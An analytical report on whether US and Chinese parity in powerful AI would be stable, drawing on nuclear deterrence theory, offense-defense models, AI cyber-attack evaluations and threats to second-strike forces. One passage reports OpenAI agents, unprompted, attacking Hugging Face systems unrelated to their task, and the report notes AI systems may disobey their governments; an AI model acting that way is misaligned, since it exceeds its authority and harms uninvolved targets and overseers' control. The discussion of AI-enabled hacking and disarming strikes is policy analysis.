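# Would a world in which the United States and China each have a "country of geniuses in a data center" be stable or dangerous?

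## The question, and the terms needed to judge it

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, uses "country of geniuses in a data center" to mean AI equal to tens of millions of people, each more capable than a Nobel laureate and working far faster than any human. He thinks nobody has built one yet. The United States and China are the two countries closest to building one, and Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China so that China takes longer to do so.

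The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel questioned that aim in an interview on 13 February 2026, asking why the United States and China shouldn't each have a country of geniuses. Amodei's answer, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, combines several claims that need separate treatment. One is that if AI turned out to favor the attacker, the result could resemble nuclear weapons but be more dangerous, because "either side could easily destroy everything". Another is that governments might misjudge their chances. The nuclear balance holds because each side deters the other, but it might be unclear which of two AIs would win a fight, and if each government put its own chances at 90 percent, a fight would become much more likely. Patel objected that this reasoning would count against letting AI spread to anyone. Amodei granted that it will spread eventually, then raised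 the worry that the world might split into two parts, one of them under an authoritarian state that would be very hard to displace.

That last worry concerns how people are governed, not whether there is a war, and it assumes a kind of peace. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* compares the outcome to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Several powers would each have powerful AI, none could overpower the others, and each would repress its own population. Such a world could be stable and still be a terrible place to live. The worry does bear on stability in one way. Amodei told Patel that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would give those governments reason to act now, in ways that could cause instability. The worry is also partly why he wants democracies to have the stronger position when the world negotiates rules for AI, a view that belongs with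 the comparison between equality and a lead.

Amodei's claims about destruction and misjudgment are the ones about war. He presented both as possibilities ("could", "if") and gave neither a probability. To judge them, a reader needs to know what conditions would give two AI powers reason to fight, and whether those conditions are likely.

### What a country of geniuses would be

In the January essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. These people stand for copies of an AI model that he first defined in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. By that definition, the model is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. It can use everything a remote worker can, including the internet, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks.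 It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train the model can later run millions of copies of it, which can work separately or together.

His figures for speed vary. In the definition, each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the passage about the 50 million, he describes AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than humans, then settles on ten actions by this country for every one by anybody else. The exact multiple probably matters less than his caveat that the physical world may respond slowly. For example, a weapon designed in an afternoon still has to be manufactured and tested.

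In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei doubles the number of geniuses to 100 million and divides them into teams of 10 million, with one each for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and other tasks. Two governments could each own a country of geniuses and still be far from equal, because one ran twice as many copies, had a better model, or had done more to put the copies to military use. Parity here means rough equality in all three. Military use may well be the slowest to arrive. Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt AI tools many months after start-ups do, because legal, security and compliance staff all have to approve them. There is little reason to expect armed forces to be quicker.

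The geniuses also might not obey. Amodei allows for motives ranging from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien", and events since then have given more reason to take that range seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents conducted cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

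Even so, the argument has to start by assuming that each government controls its own AI systems. Deterrence requires parties who can decide whether to attack, so asking whether Washington deters Beijing makes little sense if neither decides what its AI does. The assumption also leaves aside the fact that private companies build and run the leading models in the United States. The report keeps this assumption until the discussion of accidents and AI systems that act on their own, which examines whether it holds.

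### Five terms and one example

American strategists worked out the vocabulary for this kind of question in the 1950s, and a case from that decade illustrates it. At the time, the United States relied mainly on the bombers of its Strategic Air Command to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed many commentators' belief that general war had become nearly impossible once both countries had hydrogen bombs.

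Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The American bombers were supposed to deter the Soviet Union because they would take off and destroy its cities if it struck. The journalist Richard Rovere thought that very few bombers would be enough. He wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly.

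Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had taken for granted that the ten bombs would arrive. Suppose the ten bombers stood at ten different places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater itself. He put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million. What deters, then, is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. He listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force has to clear. It must

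- run safely and affordably in peacetime,
- survive the attack,
- get a decision to retaliate made and communicated,
- reach enemy territory,
- get past the air defenses,
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force must do all six of these to retaliate. The list is still useful because it shows where to look for any effect AI might have on nuclear forces.

A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables the other side's means of retaliation. The American bombers were vulnerable enough to invite one. According to Wohlstetter, the public record showed that they flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, although many people believed that a third of them were in the air and ready at any moment. Even the 4 percent included flights without bombs or with only part of their fuel. The rest of the bombers were on the ground at fewer than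 40 bases, whereas one columnist had imagined that an attacker would need to hit 400. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, an earlier study from the research institute RAND, had concluded that an invulnerable bomber force is a deterrent and a vulnerable one is "an urgent invitation".

Having as many weapons as the enemy therefore does not alone protect a country. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States set about matching Soviet bombers and rockets. Wohlstetter thought this confused deterrence with the ability to strike first, since a single outdated atomic bomb might wreck many modern aircraft on the ground. Similarly, if we learned that the United States and China had equally good AI, we would still know almost nothing about whether either could hurt the other after being attacked.

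In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for not discussing this idea, which describes how defensive measures can set off an arms race and a needless conflict. For example, an American bomber force able to blunt a badly coordinated Soviet attack would save American lives, which is a good reason to build one. But the same force would also be useful for attacking first, and Soviet planners would have to consider that. Wohlstetter returned to the problem in 1960 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, warning that such a force might suggest an intention to strike first unless it was accompanied by a very strong second-strike capability.

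Crisis stability means that neither side would gain an advantage by striking first once a confrontation has begun. Suppose both sides keep their bombers on open airfields and a dispute escalates. Neither government wants war, but each knows that whoever attacks first will catch the other's aircraft on the ground, and that the other knows this too. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether such fears could reinforce each other until a small initial chance of war became a large one, even between two rational players who understood the process.

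A set of university notes, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, puts this advantage into a formula. Let D1 be the damage the United States could do by striking first and D2 the damage it could do after absorbing a Soviet strike, with d1 and d2 for the Soviet Union. The difference D1 − D2 is the extra damage the Soviet Union suffers if it waits and lets the United States strike first, and d1 − d2 is the same penalty for the United States. Instability is then

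(D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2).

In an invented example where each side could destroy 100 cities by striking first but only 5 by striking second, the product is 95 × 95, or 9,025. If the Americans protect their bombers well enough to destroy 90 cities even after an attack, the product falls to 10 × 95, or 950. If a Soviet strike could not weaken the American force at all, the Soviet Union faces no penalty for waiting and the product is zero.

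That zero may be misleading. In the last case the Soviet bombers are still in the open, so the Americans could attack, lose 5 cities instead of 100, and perhaps consider that loss acceptable. The formula measures only mutual fear. It leaves out the temptation to strike first when only one side would gain from doing so, which could be the more important danger between two AI powers of unequal strength.

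### What counts as stable

McRae's *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*, a secret American paper from October 1958, does account for the temptation to attack by surprise. It calls a situation unstable when either the United States or the Soviet Union finds such an attack in its national interest. In McRae's account, a rational aggressor attacks only if it can do at least a certain level of damage while keeping the damage from retaliation below a level it will tolerate. An attack can therefore end in one of four ways, depending on which of these two conditions are met.

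| | Attacker's losses are tolerable | Attacker's losses are intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim suffers critical damage** | The attack pays | Deterrence |
| **Victim suffers less than critical damage** | Indecisive | The strongest deterrence |

McRae then worked out the result twice, once for a Soviet attack and once for an American one, and judged the two results together. The worst combination has both sides in the top left corner, where each can ruin the other and escape, but will be ruined if it waits. The situation is still unstable when only one side is in that corner. The other side, expecting to suffer terribly anyway, becomes more willing to accept losses from an attack of its own, and has a strong motive to arm in secret even if it has signed an agreement not to. The safest combination has both sides in the bottom right, but McRae did not think the superpowers could easily get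 there. Fewer than 100 next-generation Soviet missiles, if they arrived, could destroy the United States beyond hope of recovery. The best stability possible was therefore fear of mutual annihilation, unless somebody produced almost perfect controls or a working missile defense.

To judge Amodei's claim, this report calls a world stable if neither side expects to gain by attacking, in calm or in crisis, and small changes do not alter that. McRae's table covers calm periods. Crises need separate mention because a government that would never choose war in calm times may choose it if it believes that war is coming anyway and the only thing undecided is who fires first.

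The condition about small changes rules out a balance that holds only until the next invention. McRae found that stability deteriorated as missiles improved, unless base hardening, shelters and active defenses improved too. Wohlstetter likewise called the balance precarious because the United States could keep its deterrent only by repeatedly making hard choices about basing and defense. With AI, those choices might recur every few months.

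The word "expects" also matters, because governments act on what they believe about a war, and two governments can hold different beliefs about the same weapons. The definition covers only attacks that somebody decides to make. A war can also begin with a false alarm, or with an AI system acting on its own, even if neither side expected to gain anything.

### Why the tests come in a particular order

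The first term to clarify is "offense-dominant." It means that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, but "attacking" can mean destroying a country, disarming it or conquering it. The United States and Russia have been able to destroy each other for decades, and Amodei himself described the nuclear equilibrium to Patel as stable. So the ability to destroy the other side can't be enough to make a world of two AI powers unstable, though the ability to disarm it might be.

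Much of the rest depends on whether each country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both governments were certain that enough of the other's nuclear weapons would survive anything AI could do to them, it would matter much less whether they agreed on which AI would win a fight, because the winner would lose its cities too. A country that pulled six months ahead would have less to gain from using its lead to attack, and a country that fell behind would have less reason to strike before the gap widened. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project would also matter less if the project could not deliver a disarming strike. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei suggests that differing assessments of whether the nuclear deterrent still works could destabilize it.

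Certainty about retaliation would not prevent a false alarm and would make the consequences of one far worse, so accidents and disobedient AI systems need to be assessed separately. Retaliation and these other dangers need to be assessed before equality is compared with a lead for one side, because a lead that allows a disarming strike poses very different risks from one that merely brings more wealth or better medicine. They also need to be assessed before remedies are chosen, since a measure that protects submarines or command systems is worth most if retaliation is the weak point.

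## Does attack beat defense?

Amodei's warning to Patel was about destruction, and a technology that makes it easier to destroy a country may not help much with disarming or conquering one. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, but an attacker can't use it to occupy the city or to disarm a country whose missiles are on submarines that nobody can find.

### Easy destruction and the nuclear balance

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Although neither superpower could stop the other's nuclear missiles, Jervis called the situation "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". Attacking makes no sense if retaliation will destroy the attacker, so the effect is much the same as if defense were easy.

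He gave four reasons for treating the two as equivalent. First, security is cheap, since the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Second, both sides can have a second-strike capability at the same time. Third, if one side spends heavily on a disarming first strike, the other can offset this by spending much less on protecting its forces. Fourth, neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

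If AI merely added another way to wreck cities, it would change little between countries that can already do that and can retaliate. A new weapon would matter more if the victim couldn't tell who had used it, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) includes unattributed attacks among the ways deterrence could fail.

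### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis split offensive advantage into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on attacking forces. If so, arms races are likely. The second is whether it is better to strike or wait with the forces both sides already have, which affects how stable a crisis is. The tests of AI so far are mostly relevant to the first question.

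He then added a second variable, whether forces meant for attack look different from forces meant for defense. If they do, a government that only wants to be left alone can arm itself without frightening anyone, and an aggressor's weapons purchases reveal its intentions. Together, the two variables produce four worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides can probably be safe |
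| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Europe before the First World War came closest to the top left. Leaders believed that whoever moved first could break deep into enemy territory, and they saw little difference between armies for attack and armies for defense. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches. The superpowers' vulnerable bombers put the 1950s in the top left too, but Jervis thought that decade would have been more hazardous if leaders had understood how much they stood to gain by striking first.

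The bottom right is a world where both sides rely on missile submarines and neither can find the other's. A submarine's missiles are poorly suited to hunting other submarines, so each side can build as many missile submarines as it likes without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A government that wanted to disarm its rival would need separate equipment for tracking submarines, which the rival might notice.

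AI seems to belong in the top row. A model that searches software for flaws works equally well for repairing them and for breaking in. If Beijing learns that Washington has a better model for this, it can't tell whether Washington will use it to fix American power stations or to disable Chinese ones. It might well do both. Jervis noted that a new railway near a border caused more alarm if it had no commercial value, since only an army could want it. Data centers have obvious commercial value, so building one shows very little about a government's military plans.

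Whether AI favors attack or defense depends on the kind of attack. As long as both countries can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, defense keeps the advantage when either homeland is attacked, whatever AI does to computer networks. But Jervis expected security dilemmas to continue over interests other than the homeland, even in the safest world he described. An AI advantage for the attacker could therefore matter a lot in a fight over a third country without giving either side a reason to attack the other's cities.

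### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics say the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann answered them by defining it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to beat a $1 million one, the ratio is 3 to 1.

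This definition is clear but hard to apply. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given defense the advantage again. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis could not reach a firm judgment. One scholar he quoted said that mobile artillery favored the attacker in the nineteenth century, even though that period includes the American Civil War. Any statistical test of the theory has the same problem, because someone has to judge how much each period favored attack or defense before comparing those scores with the number of wars.

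The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its weapons often matters more than the weapons themselves. If so, a list of each side's technology won't show whether attack or defense has the advantage. Keir Lieber, in *War and the Engineers*, doubts that leaders base decisions about war on whether technology favors attack. It is still an open question whether there is a meaningful balance between attack and defense that substantially affects the likelihood of war, as Blagden (2021) asks in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*

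Researchers even disagree about whether a bigger offensive advantage is always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to pay for large forces to keep the peace, and the wars that do happen are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. That result is hard to apply to nuclear powers, because a war between them might be short and still be very destructive.

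A partial answer to the critics is to stop looking for a single balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Even within one form of conflict, people use the term differently, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists spending, damage, vulnerability and difficulty among its meanings. It concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the aim should be to help defenders either way. This is sensible advice for security policymakers, but it is less helpful for judging whether two governments would have reason to attack each other, because that depends on how well they expect the attack to work.

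### What happens when both sides improve

Two countries of geniuses would make both attackers and defenders much more capable, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that these improvements may not cancel out.

A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an attacker can walk around the end. In 1940, the German army avoided France's Maginot Line, which didn't extend along the Belgian border. Historians think cost was a significant reason for the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it, and Germany might have gained less from its extra tanks.

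Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D, with both searching at random. The share that remains unrepaired is (N − D)/N, so the number of flaws the attacker has found and can still use is, on average,

A × (N − D)/N.

The table shows this for a hypothetical program with 100 flaws. In the middle column, the attacker finds as many flaws as the defender. The last column shows how many flaws an attacker would have to find, on average, to end up with one it can still use.

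| Flaws the defender repairs | Usable flaws, if the attacker finds just as many | Flaws the attacker must find to have one it can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

When both sides go from finding 10 flaws to finding 50, the attacker benefits because they mostly find different flaws. The advantage shifts to the defender as both go from 50 to 90, because the defender has then missed few flaws that the attacker could find. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Larger armies at first let the attacker mass troops against thinly held points, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

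The last column is worse for defenders. After the defender has repaired 90 flaws, an attacker who needs only one way in has to find just 10, so attacking still takes much less work than defending. This remains true until repairs are almost complete. At that point, having the better AI hardly helps the attacker, because even an AI that found all 100 flaws could use only one against a defender who had repaired 99.

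The model assumes the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If their AI systems tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools' discoveries might overlap more than human researchers' do. The model also assumes nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers, including AI ones, constantly write new code. Most importantly, it assumes the defender does the work of finding and fixing flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if attackers invest and defenders don't, attackers gain the advantage.

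Suppose both sides in the example find 90 flaws, but the defender has installed only 60 of its 90 fixes so far. The attacker can now use 36 flaws instead of 9. This delay makes the defender four times as exposed, even though its AI is just as good as before.

### What tests of AI hacking have found

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Amodei's company, could attack computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

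AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It failed on a second network that simulated industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests the model finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that there were two versions of the model and that the later one was much stronger, which may explain some of the difference.

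These networks were easier targets than a government's would be, because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could succeed against well-defended ones.

AI models have quickly become better at cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security company Irregular produced from work with OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.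 OpenAI claims that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. If that is right, the caveat about weak defenses applies less than it did in April.

Good defenses give the defender some advantages that these tests leave out. A network can have many layers of defense, and an intruder has to get through all of them before anyone notices. A hypothetical intruder with a 50 percent chance of getting through each of 10 layers would get through all of them about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI raised the chance at each layer to 60 percent, the intruder would succeed about once in 165 attempts, but adding four more layers would cancel that gain. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds a similar relationship in a more detailed model. A small change in the relative speed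 of attack and detection has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks, but the defender can make up for it with only a linear increase in the number of defenses.

Defenders can also slow attacks down, for example by locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions. Attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. Both limit what an AI can gain from thinking faster than people.

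### How much AI has helped defenders

The best evidence on the defender's side comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. In early 2026 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports about Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Mozilla then built its own system for running AI models on its code and used it with Mythos Preview.

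In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. In a single release, Firefox 150, it fixed 271 security bugs that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and it put 180 of them in one of its two most serious categories. Some of the bugs Mozilla has fixed recently were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also describes attacks that failed. The AI repeatedly tried a way of escaping from the part of the browser that isolates websites, but an earlier change to Firefox's design stopped it each time.

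Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so the 423 fixes don't prove that defense is winning. In terms of the 100-flaw example, Mozilla may have gone from 10 to 50 or from 50 to 90. Mozilla thinks there are more bugs to find, and outsiders reported 41 of the bugs it fixed in April. It would be a better sign if a stronger model searched the same code and found very little.

Firefox is also an unusually favorable case. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla can send a fix to its users over the internet. Even so, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, partly to protect people who are slow to update. The delay could be much longer for a power station or a weapons system, where engineers may have to test a change and shut down equipment before installing it, and finding flaws faster doesn't speed up those steps. Early on,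 then, AI may help attackers most against old equipment that is hard to repair, even if it eventually makes new software very secure.

### Biology and drones

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A plausible but speculative explanation, from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very good model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

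People have measured progress in the underlying science. According to Generous and colleagues, accuracy on the hardest problems in a protein-structure competition rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, an AI system that has already predicted structures almost as accurate as experimental measurements. But knowing a protein's structure helps people design both drugs and toxins, so we can't tell from faster progress which side gains. Much would depend on how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

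A government considering a biological attack would also have to worry about the disease reaching its own population. The greater danger to deterrence may be uncertainty about who was responsible. An engineered disease could look like a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, and the victim's government might hesitate to retaliate against a country that denied releasing it.

The case for drones is theoretical too. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defense against drone swarms might follow the same pattern as software flaws, where growing numbers help the attacker first and the defender later. The defender comes out ahead only if it can cover every point the drones could attack and win at nearly every point it has fully covered. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions. If drone defense does, two countries that could each build millions of drones would have a hard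 time invading each other, but they might go through a dangerous period before reaching those numbers. Drawing a conclusion from one recent war would be risky, given what happened to the first conclusions about the 1973 war.

### Which of these could disarm a country?

Conquest is the least plausible of the three aims. Jervis pointed out that oceans let a defender hold off a larger force, because the attacker can carry only a few troops across at a time and they are very vulnerable on the way. Drone swarms might make it easier to take an island or to defend one. But occupying the United States or China would still mean controlling hundreds of millions of people in a country with nuclear weapons.

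A biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people, but it is badly suited to disarming an opponent because disease takes time to spread and would not reach submarine crews already at sea. Drones might do better against aircraft and missile launchers on land if they could get close enough undetected, but they too would have trouble with submarines.

A cyber attack could plausibly disarm a state without destroying any missiles, because retaliation depends on computers and communications, and the attacker might only need to block the order to launch. But the attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because failure could bring nuclear retaliation. A method that works in 6 of 10 attempts is a serious threat to an office network but would be far too unreliable for a disarming strike. The attacker would also have trouble knowing its chances beforehand, because the defender might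 repair the secret flaw the attack relied on, and the attacker might not find out until the attack failed.

AI might also help disarm a state through scientific research. Generous and colleagues point to problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as breaking codes and detecting submarines. They estimate that a team of six human experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for a code-breaking method. AI systems could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search might be worthwhile even if almost all of them failed. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They didn't find this very reassuring, because a country that made one would try to keep it secret.

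## Would nuclear retaliation survive?

Even a secret breakthrough in detecting submarines would not disarm a country that could still retaliate with land-based missiles. On the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy all of the other side's weapons, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive AI, because all three are extremely hard and the defender can respond to each. They are much less sure it would survive if AI improves faster than governments can adapt.

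### The two arsenals

Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that the American stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads. Their *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* puts China's at about 620. China has never published a figure, so this estimate relies on satellite images, official statements and other public sources. The Pentagon expects China's stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

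The location of warheads matters at least as much as their number. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China stores almost all of its warheads away from its missiles, and perhaps 34 were on launchers in January 2026. In a crisis, specialized units would have to bring the rest to the missile brigades by road and rail. China has 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, but Kristensen and colleagues think only a little over 300 of them may have missiles assigned.

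The two countries have different weaknesses. The most secure American weapons are on submarines, while China depends mainly on land-based missiles. China's submarine force is small, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025), its submarines cannot hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate. A breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore hurt the United States more, while better tracking of trucks that carry nuclear missiles would hurt only China, because the United States has none.

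### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening for them. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but the ocean distorts it, and the growing noise of commercial shipping helps drown it out. Engineers also design submarines to be very quiet. According to Winter-Levy, they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

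AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence. A faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and a tiny wake in a satellite radar image might each mean nothing alone, but a model comparing thousands of such signals might pick out a submarine. The main obstacle is collecting the signals. Covering an ocean could take millions of sensors or an enormous fleet of underwater drones, and today's drones have limited endurance and can't communicate covertly over long distances. Some sensors would have to go into waters where the other side could destroy them. The other side could also jam them, or deceive them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. So a country might quickly work out how to detect submarines and still need years to build a system that tracks them all.

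Pruet, Makanju and colleagues are more worried in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

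The tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to project the effect. One possibility they discuss is magnetic sensors made from superconductors, which would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. Researchers are using AI to look for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

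The example is more convincing as evidence of how slowly the defender can respond. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first Columbia submarine began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031. (One of them, Jason Pruet, is also the lead author of the OpenAI paper, so the two warnings are not independent.) Kristensen and Korda report a 17-month delay to the submarine's deployment, so the navy has to keep up to five older submarines in service longer. If China learned to detect the submarines now in use, the United States could not replace them in time and would have to rely on quicker measures, such as changing patrol routes, adding decoys and attacking the sensors.

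A superpower's submarines can be exposed for years before the country adapts. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

### Tracking missile trucks

China's mobile missiles travel on large trucks that can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath camouflage nets. An attacker would probably use nuclear weapons against the whole area where a truck might be, so the size of that area is crucial.

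Suppose analysts take 15 minutes to find a truck in a satellite image, and the attacker's missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometers an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. If AI made the analysis instant, the area would shrink to about 1,260 square kilometers. If the attacker also fired from a submarine nearby, so that the missile arrived in 10 minutes, it would shrink to about 140. But if the driver went twice as fast, that last figure would rise to 560. (Real trucks mostly have to stay on roads, which makes the attacker's job easier.)

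AI is well suited to this search. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training a model. But the countermeasures are cheap. China can put netting over roads and build decoy trucks, and in a war it might shoot down satellites. China doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do this, because these measures only have to leave the attacker unsure whether it has found every launcher.

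Silos have the opposite problem, since everybody knows where they are. China has begun building about 350 new ones since 2020, and those in its three large silo fields are about three kilometers apart, so an attacker would probably need at least one warhead for each. It would also have to attack the empty silos unless it was sure which ones were empty. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 silos in these fields contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They nevertheless think that no adversary could prevent China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China can disperse launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas.

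### Disabling command and warning systems

An attacker might be able to block the order to launch with software alone, whereas finding submarines and trucks takes a lot of hardware. Winter-Levy worries most about this route, although he stresses how little outsiders know about it. The American command system alone consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command centers and communications links.

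AI would make no difference to some parts of a nuclear command system. A command bunker 700 meters underground can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if the attacker knows exactly where it is. The command networks are harder to judge. They are probably among the best protected that any government has, and many have backups that run on different software or frequencies. An intruder would also need to stay inside unnoticed for a long time, and a defender that noticed might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Even a successful intrusion might only delay retaliation, which would help the attacker mainly if it could use the extra time to destroy the defender's weapons.

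Some countries have also prepared for losing their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system, often called Dead Hand, to launch automatically if its leadership was gone. China seems more vulnerable to losing its leaders. Its Central Military Commission tightly controls nuclear weapons, and crews need an order and, in most cases, a delivery of warheads before they can launch. This makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it gives an attacker more steps to interrupt.

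The United States also has a bottleneck because, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a government worried about AI-enabled assassination might let other people give the order, or build its own dead-hand system, even though this would increase the risk of an accidental launch.

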